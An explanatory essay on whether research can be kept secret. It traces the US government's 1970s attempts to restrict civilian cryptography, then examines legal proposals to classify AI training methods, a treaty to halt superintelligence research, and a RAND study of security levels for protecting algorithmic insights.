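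With air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter and a fireball about 140 meters in radius after 0.025 seconds, this gives about 10¹⁴ joules, or 25,000 tons of TNT. The estimate shows how powerful the bomb was, but not how to build one. Similarly, testing an AI model mostly shows what it can do, not how to build it, although users can run as many tests as they like.

A nuclear test is also hard to hide. The United States detected the first Soviet test from air samples collected by a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska, according to the National Security Archive. A laboratory that trains a model and uses it only internally leaves no such trace except its electricity use.

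## Cryptography: the attempt to restrict civilian research

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is a closer match for AI research than nuclear weapons are. It is mathematics, so it needs no rare material. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, did almost all the cryptographic research in the United States. People in universities and companies then began working on it for civilian reasons, while governments cared about the same results for war and spying.

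In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper hears everything they send. Before that, the two people had to exchange a key privately in advance. Suppose they publicly choose the numbers 17 and 3. One secretly picks 6, raises 3 to the 6th power, divides by 17 and announces the remainder, 15. The other secretly picks 7, does the same and announces 11. The first then raises 11 to the 6th power, the second raises 15 to the 7th, and both divide by 17. Each gets a remainder of 8, which is their key. The eavesdropper knows 17, 3, 15 and 11, but has to work backward to find the secret powers. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody has publicly shown a practical way to do it on ordinary computers with well-chosen numbers more than 600 digits long.

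In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, a cipher in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a second, private key can decrypt it. Such methods, called public-key cryptography, protect most internet traffic today.

### The letter to the IEEE and the orders of 1978

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to present more of it at a symposium. Meyer warned that publishing on encryption could violate arms export rules. He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee concluded he had acted on his own initiative.

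Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal. Neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to cover the work, and a prosecution under the arms export law might fail on free-speech grounds. But he told Hellman that Stanford could not go to jail for him if he were convicted (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Two of Hellman's students had planned to speak at the symposium, but after talking to their families, they stood on the stage while Hellman gave their presentations. The government took no action.

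Hellman had earlier tried to prevent a conflict by asking NSA staff which topics to avoid, but they would not tell him. AI researchers would have the same problem if the list of restricted methods were secret.

In the spring of 1978, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, not to disclose the principles of an encryption device he had invented to anyone except federal agents. His university had applied for a patent on the device. If he disobeyed, he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason for the order and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. According to an internal NSA history released in 2021, the agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, requested the Seattle order because he had decided to "err on the side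 of national security" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, 2021).

Both cases caused an uproar in the press. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October. Publicity may not have been the only reason. *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) credits the university administration's efforts for the withdrawal of what seems to be Davida's order. Bremer's side had not used the formal procedure for getting an order lifted.

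### How secrecy orders work

The government issued both orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Unlike classification under a president's executive order, a secrecy order can cover an invention that the government neither owns nor paid for. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets out the main steps:

1. The Patent Office screens applications and shows suspect ones to defense agencies.
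2. If an agency's head thinks that disclosure would harm national security, the patent commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent.
3. The order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed any number of times. In a war or a declared national emergency, it continues without renewal.
4. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.
5. The inventor can also claim compensation. If the two sides can't agree on a settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor has to sue for more.

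An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent and any claim to compensation, as well as risking prison.

The list of topics that trigger a review is classified. The last readable version, from 1971, includes inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). That version and a heavily redacted list from 2009 both have a heading for computers.

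At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The government had imposed 356 new ones in the previous 12 months, more than in the preceding four years combined. *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), gave the latest available figure, 6,543, in February 2026. Most of these orders cover work that the government did or paid for. Private inventors received none of the new orders in fiscal 2024 and 18 in fiscal 2025. Partly because the orders affect so few private inventors, courts have rarely had to consider whether the law is constitutional.

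An AI company can avoid secrecy orders by keeping its training methods as trade secrets and not applying for patents, so the Patent Office never sees them. An inventor who wants to publish can also avoid an order, because US law allows publication up to a year before the patent application. *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and MIT applied for a patent that December. Readers sent in 7,000 requests for the technical report, so an order would have come too late to keep RSA secret. Nestor notes that a 2013 change in patent law made such early disclosure easier, and proposes narrowing the exception for inventions that fall under the secrecy law.

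### Inman's campaign

Inman visited researchers in California to find out why they were working on cryptography. He thought the only buyers of encryption besides governments were drug dealers. The researchers told him that businesses would need to protect their computers and that the government would not do it for them. He accepted that they had a point, but still worried that foreign governments would adopt codes his agency could not break.

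The NSA also had good reason to want secrets kept for a long time. Some of the code machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after World War II, and the agency was designing others to last until 2030. A paper that exposed a weakness in one of these machines could do harm for as long as the machine stayed in use. Few AI training methods would need protection for nearly that long.

An internal NSA panel gave Inman three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade researchers to cooperate. He first sought a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which might have made some cryptography born secret. According to an NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the bill was "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to lift Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

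The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. It already reviewed cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American basic research, and it had approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to the NSA history, Rivest's proposal was so general that the reviewers "did not spot the threat". Those reviewers were experts, so officials may also fail to identify dangerous AI research before it is done.

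In 1980 Inman told the NSF that publishing the results of new proposals by Rivest and Adleman would seriously harm national security, and the NSA offered to discuss funding the work. Adleman feared that his research would be classified, and he eventually got an NSF grant. Its terms required him to report any results that might need classifying and to hold them back for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest and negotiated a different version.

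### Voluntary review of papers

In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group, a committee of academics that also included the NSA's general counsel, recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency could ask for changes or delays, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two of its members and the president's science adviser would choose three. Gregory Breit's wartime system for uranium papers had worked similarly, except that journals had followed his committee's decisions, while cryptographers were free to ignore the NSA's requests.

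Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought it would be hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two. The agency and the authors resolved both cases. This suggests that the system placed little burden on researchers. It is weaker evidence of how well the system protected secrets, because anyone with a highly sensitive result could choose not to send it to the NSA. The agency feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through this way.

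The system lasted about a decade and never became compulsory. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it fell apart because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

Wallerstein doubted that review would work as well in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the work because it used cryptography itself. By contrast, NeurIPS, one of several large AI conferences, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. A review limited to the leading laboratories' training methods would be far easier to manage, but those laboratories already publish little about them.

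### The Corson report and Directive 189

In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, urged scientists in other fields to accept similar reviews and warned that they otherwise risked harsher laws. His examples included computers, lasers and crop forecasts. That August, about 100 papers were withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected.

The National Academies had already asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to find out how much the Soviet Union gained from open American science. The panel received classified intelligence briefings and published its report in September 1982. It concluded that the Soviet Union was getting a great deal of American technology, but very little of it from universities or scientific papers. The panel thought the United States would be better protected by staying ahead,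 which it called "security by accomplishment", than by secrecy.

The panel wanted most university research to stay free of restrictions, and the government to classify the small part that clearly needed it. It also described a gray area, where milder restrictions might be justified if research met all of these conditions:

- the field was moving quickly from basic science to applications
- the research had direct military uses, or was about production methods with both military and civilian uses
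- the Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term
- the United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries that protected the information equally well

If China replaces the Soviet Union in the panel's conditions, some frontier AI research could plausibly meet the first three. The fourth is much harder to meet because Chinese laboratories develop and publish strong methods. Even in the gray area, the panel would have let the funding agency ask for changes to a paper but not block it. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that the panel recommended limits on using contract clauses to control scientific information.

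President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189. It covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, these results should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, agencies are to use classification, and they may impose other restrictions only if a law provides for them, as export law sometimes does. An agency therefore has to decide whether a project is secret, preferably before it awards the money, and can't pressure researchers informally once they have results. Universities can then refuse secret work, and many do.

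Later administrations reaffirmed the directive, but it gives AI companies little protection because its definition excludes proprietary research.

### Bernstein v. United States

After Inman's bill failed, export law remained the government's main way to control civilian cryptography. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption method and its source code. The department ruled that both were munitions and that he needed a license. He sued in 1995.

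A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals court panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. But the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed the case in 2003. Bernstein had won every ruling on the main question, yet the case left no binding appeals decision that an AI researcher could rely on.

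The export rules had also become hard to defend for practical reasons. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code, even though anyone abroad could buy the book and type the code in. A 1999 survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so the rules were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreigners.

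In January 2000, more than 22 years after Meyer's letter, the government allowed companies to export most encryption products of any strength after a technical review. People who put source code on the internet only had to notify the government. The government's efforts to stop researchers from publishing had largely failed, but its restrictions on what companies could sell abroad had lasted much longer.

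### Two discoveries that stayed hidden

While the NSA was trying to limit what academics published, the academics did not know that government mathematicians had already made some of the same discoveries. The dates of two of these discoveries show how wrong outsiders can be about secret research.

In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, wrote a secret paper showing that public-key cryptography was possible. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a working method, essentially the same as RSA. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, had worked out the Diffie–Hellman exchange by 1976. GCHQ made their work public in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

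The second concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977 for civilian use. DES repeatedly mixes a message with the key and uses fixed tables to replace parts of the result. The NSA had been involved in the design, and nobody would fully explain how the tables were chosen. Some outsiders suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in them.

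IBM's designers were in fact protecting the cipher against an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which they knew about in 1974. Computers mix in a key with an operation written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For two messages *a* and *b* and a key *k*:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

Mixing the same key into two messages doesn't change how they differ, so an attacker who knows the difference beforehand also knows it afterward. The tables then turn some differences into others more often than chance would. The attacker can therefore narrow down the possible keys by encrypting many pairs of chosen messages and comparing the results.

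In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well and that small changes to the cipher's substitution tables would have made it much weaker. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that the designers of DES had known of the attack. The NSA had also known of it and had asked IBM to keep quiet about it.

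| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Gap | Secret work revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography is possible | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months | December 1997 |
| A working cipher of the RSA type | November 1973 | August 1977 | 3 years 9 months | December 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years | 1994 |

Outsiders had been wrong about the tables, but they were right that the DES key was too short. Diffie and Hellman argued in the 1970s that a well-funded agency could build a machine to try every key. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the NSA had tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys, so a 56-bit key takes 1/256 as long to find by trial as a 64-bit one. In 1979 Inman publicly called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered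 with the standard to weaken it. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

Diffie and Hellman could judge the key length because it was public and they could do the arithmetic themselves, but they could not judge the tables without knowing about an attack that was still secret.

### Did the secrecy work?

Both discoveries stayed secret for a long time. Neither is known to have leaked before outsiders made it themselves, and the public did not learn of GCHQ's work for almost 28 years. Knowing about differential cryptanalysis early could also have been very useful. In 1987 the Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL that was highly vulnerable to the attack, so the NSA could probably have broken it years before academics learned how. If a government could hide an AI method for even four years, about a quarter of the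 time it took outsiders to discover differential cryptanalysis, that would be an enormous lead in AI.

Secrecy did not stop others from making the same discoveries. The NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, although it regarded their technique as classified. Britain also seems to have gained little from discovering public-key cryptography first. GCHQ is not known to have used it in practice before outsiders published it, and others got the credit and the patents. So although academics in 1975 were years behind in knowledge, they were probably not far behind in practical capability. A secret AI training method would be different if a laboratory immediately used it to build stronger models.

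The length of the gaps also depended on how many outsiders were looking. Very few civilians worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas many thousands now work on AI, so someone should rediscover a hidden idea sooner. But Diffie and Hellman needed little more than pencil and paper, while testing an AI training method can take more computing power than any university has. Other companies, including Chinese ones, are therefore the most likely to rediscover a frontier method, and they may not publish it either.

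Inman later said that less foreign traffic had ended up encrypted than he had feared. This is strong evidence against his original warnings, since he had a strong reason to defend them. But he explained that for a long time hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption. That explanation does not carry over to AI, which more than a billion people already use. Inman also said that, in hindsight, he would have been more interested in how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's, and he cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet.

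Both gaps are known only because GCHQ and IBM eventually revealed what they had done. The table omits any discovery that a government still keeps secret and that nobody outside has made, so the typical gap could be longer than these cases suggest.

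## A legal scheme for classifying AI research

After Admiral Inman's cryptography bill failed, nuclear energy remained the only subject on which American law treats private ideas as secret from the start. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) examines what it would take to do the same for AI. Alex Mark, a fellow of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, did the legal analysis under the supervision of Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI calls the paper a starting point because the subject is outside its team's expertise. Mark aims to protect the public from AI that nobody can control, rather than to beat China.

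### What the law would contain

Mark outlines a law but does not draft one or list the methods it would make secret. The paper advises against banning whole fields of research and would have the law cover only work that poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The Atomic Energy Act names the three subjects it covers, but an AI law on Mark's terms would leave officials to decide which training methods met that standard, and researchers would have to guess which ones did.

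No agency has the power to do this now, so Congress would have to give it explicitly to a new or existing agency. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to settle questions of great economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark doubts that the president could use the Defense Production Act instead, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to stop people from publishing.

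The law would bind private researchers, as nuclear law does. Research within its scope would be secret from the moment it was created, even if university scientists did it. This would reverse the presumption in the executive order on classification (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*), which forbids officials to classify information when they have significant doubt about the need. Mark would also use the nuclear procedure for declassification, which since 1954 has let officials release data that no longer poses an "undue risk".

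A list of dangerous methods could be out of date before it took effect. A major regulation can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 days in public comment and another 90 days in final review, about eight months in total. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. Mark therefore wants Congress to exempt the agency from both the reviews and the comment period. This would remove one of the few chances outside observers have to see what the government plans to keep secret and to object.

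Mark admits that enforcement would be very hard. AI research needs no plutonium, and people can share it from a laptop.

### The test for prior restraint

Congress could solve the problems of authority and speed by passing a law, but a law cannot override the First Amendment. Mark therefore sees prior restraint as the main constitutional obstacle to classifying AI research.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's Pentagon Papers decision of 1971. *The New York Times* had obtained a copy of the Defense Department's classified history of the Vietnam War. Classification did not by itself stop the newspaper from publishing it, so the government had to ask the courts to forbid publication. The Supreme Court refused, saying that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against it and that the government had not met its burden of justifying one.

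Mark says that the government must prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Those words come from a concurring opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only one other justice joined. The Court's short opinion did not specify how strong the government's proof must be. The test is less settled than Mark suggests, and a court facing a serious AI danger might accept weaker proof.

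The classic example of a justified restraint on publication, from a 1931 case, is a ban on publishing the sailing date of a troop ship in wartime. An enemy who read the date could use it to attack the ship. Publishing an AI training method rarely causes harm so directly, because a reader would still have to build a model with it and then use the model to hurt someone.

The government's only real success was the 1979 injunction against *The Progressive*, when it could point to the destruction hydrogen bombs cause. Mark wrote in 2025 that AI had caused no comparable destruction. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos are stronger evidence of danger, but they are evidence about a finished model and would not prove that publishing the method behind it would cause immediate harm.

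The government can also prosecute after publication. According to the Free Speech Center's *Classified Documents*, people who publish classified information have little constitutional protection outside prior restraint cases. Even if a judge refused to block a paper, its author could still face a criminal trial. Mark notes that prosecutors often avoid such trials because they can expose more secrets, which is one reason courts have said so little about classified research. The threat of prosecution might still be enough to deter a researcher with a career to protect.

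### Three examples

If a company discovered a training method that halved its costs and wanted to keep it secret, prior restraint would hardly matter to it. The company would be more likely to complain that the law interfered with its property rights, especially if it couldn't license the method or let foreign employees work on it. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Courts might protect trade secrets from some kinds of government interference, according to Lawfare, but the law is unpredictable. Mark leaves the question of compensation aside.

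Free speech would matter more to the company's employees. If they had signed government secrecy agreements, their free speech claims would probably fail. The Free Speech Center reports that a federal appeals court upheld several agencies' rules on reviewing manuscripts before publication because it found them a reasonable way to protect national security. Another appeals court let the FBI stop Twitter from publishing how many national security demands for user data it had received during six months of 2013. An AI company that learned its own test results through a classified government process might similarly be unable to publish even a summary. The unpublished method is the easiest of the three examples to classify. Classifying it could stop former employees from describing it to outside observers, though no published paper would be lost.

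Suppose a university professor with no government money writes a paper on an algorithm that trains models with a third less computing power. She is much harder to silence because she is writing for other scientists and wants to publish. *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science* concludes that forcing scientific journals to censor papers would usually be an unconstitutional prior restraint unless the government had a compelling interest. It discusses a dispute over two bird flu papers that described how to adapt the virus to spread between mammals. Fischer and colleagues recount that a federal advisory board recommended restricting the papers in 2011. The board could only make a request, but a born secret law would let the government order such restrictions.

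To defend that order, officials would have to show that the professor's paper would cause direct and immediate damage. Her algorithm would be as useful to a hospital as to a hacker, and it would cause no harm until someone trained a model and misused it. A court following the Pentagon Papers decision would probably let her publish. Government funding weakens her position, but it is unclear whether a grant for unclassified research can require her to submit papers for review. The government's case is strongest when it has properly classified the research.

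The third example is code that a developer has already released. Mark thinks the First Amendment probably protects training code, because engineers read and discuss it as they would any other text. Bernstein won his rulings on encryption code for much the same reason. Model weights are billions of numbers that people do not read as an argument or explanation, so Mark thinks the case for protecting them is weaker.

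Courts have also allowed many restrictions on what code does. They upheld an indictment for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors and limits on code that helps people make untraceable guns. A rule aimed at what code does, rather than the ideas in it, has to meet a less demanding test. The government would therefore have a better chance against released code than against the professor's paper. Winning would achieve less, though, because a court order to take the files down would not recall the copies already made. The *Progressive* case collapsed for this reason after one newspaper printed a letter.

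### Licensing as an alternative

Mark thinks the government could more easily require developers to get a license before releasing a powerful model. Licensing is also a form of prior restraint if the First Amendment protects models, but courts accept it when the rules are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. The government would also have to give a company a hearing before taking away its license, except in an emergency.

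The Commerce Department's 2026 review of Claude Fable 5 shows what can happen without such rules. Anthropic restored the model in July after a 19-day suspension, with safeguards the department had reviewed. The newsletter speechmap objected in *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* that the government had published no standard and provided no way to challenge the result.

How much First Amendment protection a model's answers have is still in dispute. One judge wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The advocacy group TechFreedom attacks that view in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), warning that it would let the government dictate what AI can say. Mark expects courts to treat the answers as the speech of the people using the model. If they do, a licensing test based on the text a model produces might have to be narrowly designed to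 serve a compelling government interest.

Mark thinks some tests could meet that standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans from training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. Mark compares this with preventing AI from helping people make biological weapons. He thinks some judges would find the risk of losing control of AI too speculative. The case is less helpful for classifying research, because the law it upheld still let Americans publish their views independently of those groups.

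Licensing would also leave researchers free to publish their methods, and outside observers could still test any model that got a license. Those observers might not see the evidence behind the licensing decision, because the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets.

### The GovAI ranking

In March 2021 Fischer and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford University, ranked ten powers over AI that the US government might use for national security, and put a born secret law last.

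| Rank | Power | Their assessment in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research funding | Already in use, more likely |
| 2 | Limits on foreign investment | Already in use, more likely |
| 3 | Export controls | Already in use, more likely |
| 4 | Stricter visa checks | In limited use, more plausible |
| 5 | More visas for AI workers | Major reforms unlikely |
| 6 | Secrecy orders on patents | Perhaps in use in isolated cases |
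| 7 | Voluntary review of papers | Unlikely unless security concerns rise substantially |
| 8 | Defense Production Act | Unlikely unless security concerns rise substantially |
| 9 | Antitrust cases | Unlikely for security reasons |
| 10 | Born secret law | Very unlikely unless security concerns rise substantially |

One reason they gave was that nuclear research was already secret and government-funded when Congress restricted it in 1946, whereas companies pay for most advanced AI research. They also expected researchers to challenge the law under the First Amendment, and companies to sue for their losses or consider moving abroad. Finally, they thought secrecy would clash with the open culture of AI research and that the government had no obvious motive for it in 2021.

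The last two reasons are much weaker now because the leading laboratories publish little about their training methods and officials increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security. The reasons about private funding and the First Amendment still hold. The history of the Defense Production Act is a reason not to rely too much on the ranking. Fischer and colleagues found it difficult to imagine why or how the government would apply the act to AI, but President Biden used it in October 2023 to require reports from AI developers. That order remained in force, without a court challenge, until President Trump revoked it.

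### Does nuclear law already cover some AI models?

The government may not need a new law to restrict a model that can explain how to build a nuclear weapon. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that the Atomic Energy Act could already apply, because it covers weapon designs wherever they come from. If a model worked out a design from public sources, its answer could still be Restricted Data, as the government argued the *Progressive* article was.

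Zhang and Henderson, both at Princeton University, distinguish between models by whether the public can download the weights. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only a dangerous answer would be secret. If anyone can download the weights, users can remove the safeguards, so the model itself, or the part that holds the nuclear information, might be secret from the moment training put the information there.

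Zhang and Henderson think a company's own safety warnings could count against it, because guilt can depend on whether the company had reason to expect harm. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. A prosecutor could quote such a statement to show that a developer knew the danger. This would give companies a reason to say less in public about what their models can do, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge them.

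The risk should grow as models improve. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper using public information. Zhang and Henderson expected models to come closer to the law's limits as they approached the ability of students like him. The best models of 2026 are well past that level in physics.

Their interpretation is plausible, but no court has tested it. The secrecy may also be less automatic than they suggest, because the 1998 regulation on privately produced information would probably require a written decision about a particular model or answer. The act also wouldn't cover a training method that made models better at everything, because that isn't data about nuclear weapons or materials.

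The act could still limit what outsiders report. A university researcher who got a working bomb design from a model could probably say that the model was dangerous, but might break the law by publishing the design as proof. Without that proof, readers would have to trust the researcher or the government.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for nuclear secrets. The largest laboratories can ask officials privately, but smaller ones may not know whom to ask. They note that the federal law might override state laws on the same risk. They also wonder whether secrecy is the right tool, since controlling how people use the information may be better if an ordinary person can get it from a model.

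### Restricting research to prevent superintelligence

Scher, who supervised Mark's paper, also helped write a proposal for much broader limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could kill everyone, whichever country built it.

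The treaty would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the ban would cover new models on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but think a limit on computing power would fail without them. If better methods go on tripling efficiency every year, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today will need fewer after *t* years:

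calculations needed = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

The treaty would let people keep small groups of chips without monitoring, up to roughly the power of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Such a group would take two years to do 10²⁴ calculations but only about a week to do 10²². After a little over four years, 10²² calculations would be enough to do what took 10²⁴ at the start, so someone with an unmonitored group could do that work in a week. A single discovery could shorten the four years, since the transformer alone may have been worth about two years of progress.

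The treaty would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training AI across scattered computers or avoiding the treaty's limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. In the United States, the ban on publishing would face the same constitutional test as Mark's law, because a treaty cannot override the First Amendment. Refusing to fund the research would be legally easier.

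Aschenbrenner wants American research to continue in secret so that the United States stays ahead. Scher and colleagues want such research to stop in every country, and accept that the United States would give up its lead. Secrecy from China would defeat their purpose, because neither country would stop unless it could check that the other had stopped.

The treaty would require countries to register the location and type of their larger groups of chips. Inspectors could use cameras and power readings to check what the chips were doing, and rerun some of the work to confirm that operators had described it truthfully. The United States and China could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. If the treaty's governing council suspected a hidden project, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

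Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, so tracking many of them may be possible. They concede that a few people using ordinary computers to work on a different kind of AI would be much harder to find.

The public would see far less than the monitors. The international office would give everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. Reports on researchers would go to the council, with as much sensitive information as possible kept confidential. The treaty would cancel nondisclosure agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and it would offer whistleblowers asylum. But it defines whistleblowers as people who report to the coalition or a member government, so it does not promise the same protection to someone who tells a journalist.

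If the halt worked, outside observers would have little progress in general-purpose AI to judge. But they would have to trust the two governments' assurances that the halt was working, and Chinese officials would know more about American AI research than American voters would.

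## RAND's study of whether algorithmic advances can be kept secret

Proposals to classify AI methods assume that the methods can be kept secret. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND published what they call the first systematic roadmap for doing so. They asked what security a company would probably need if it wanted to protect a particular insight from a particular kind of attacker.

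They do not recommend a level of security, pick the insights that deserve protection or call for classification. They write that a company could reasonably guard its model weights at the second-highest of their five security levels and its methods at the second-lowest if it thought thieves were more likely to want the weights. Nevo, one of the team, has gone further elsewhere. His *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to make the highest level available to American companies in case the country comes to need it.

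### How the study worked

Twenty experts took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten in writing. The researchers also interviewed eight experts at greater length. The experts rated how feasible each kind of theft was and how well each defense would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find where the defenses at each level were too weak or too strong.

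Most of the experts worked in security, including four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human spying. Only one was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The study is therefore more useful for judging which measures would prevent theft than for judging what researchers would lose. It also relies on expert opinion rather than tests in which someone tried to steal information.

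Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide algorithmic insights into three groups. The first covers the design and training of a model, including ways to clean data. The second covers techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The third covers ways to run a finished model more cheaply or get better answers from it. Model weights, raw data and knowledge that is already public do not count as algorithmic insights.

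### Why a method is harder to guard than a file

An earlier RAND study on model weights set a simple rule even at its second security level, which was to keep the weights on servers and never on laptops. That rule prevents many kinds of theft. No such rule would work for a training recipe, which exists as code on developers' machines, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who wrote it. A thief needs only one of these, and guarding the code doesn't stop a developer from revealing the recipe in conversation at a conference.

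A method is harder to steal when it is a long program rather than a short idea, and when only a few people, rather than every engineer, need to use it.

The researchers list 44 routes by which an insight could leak. They took 38 from the study of model weights and added six, mainly because people can reveal a method in conversation. The experts worried most about human spying and careless talk, and thought even an amateur could exploit some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

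### The five levels

Each level includes the measures below it and is meant for a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker | What the organization does | What staff would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Encrypts disks, requires more than a password and watches for intruders | Very little |
| 2 | One professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Shares sensitive research only with teams that need it | Security training and formal exit procedures |
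| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Creates formal compartments with code names and monitors transfers between them | Background screening, spot checks and no personal devices for research |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and a state behind them | Disconnects key systems from the internet and gives each compartment its own encryption keys | Travel limits, review of publications and searches on leaving |
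| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years and $1 billion | Gives the most sensitive compartments separate buildings, staff and suppliers | Clearances, no remote work and possibly living on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many AI companies may already meet the first two levels and that security-conscious defense contractors work at something like level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to defend against attackers like the Chinese intelligence services that worry Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers. The researchers say only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the strongest states.

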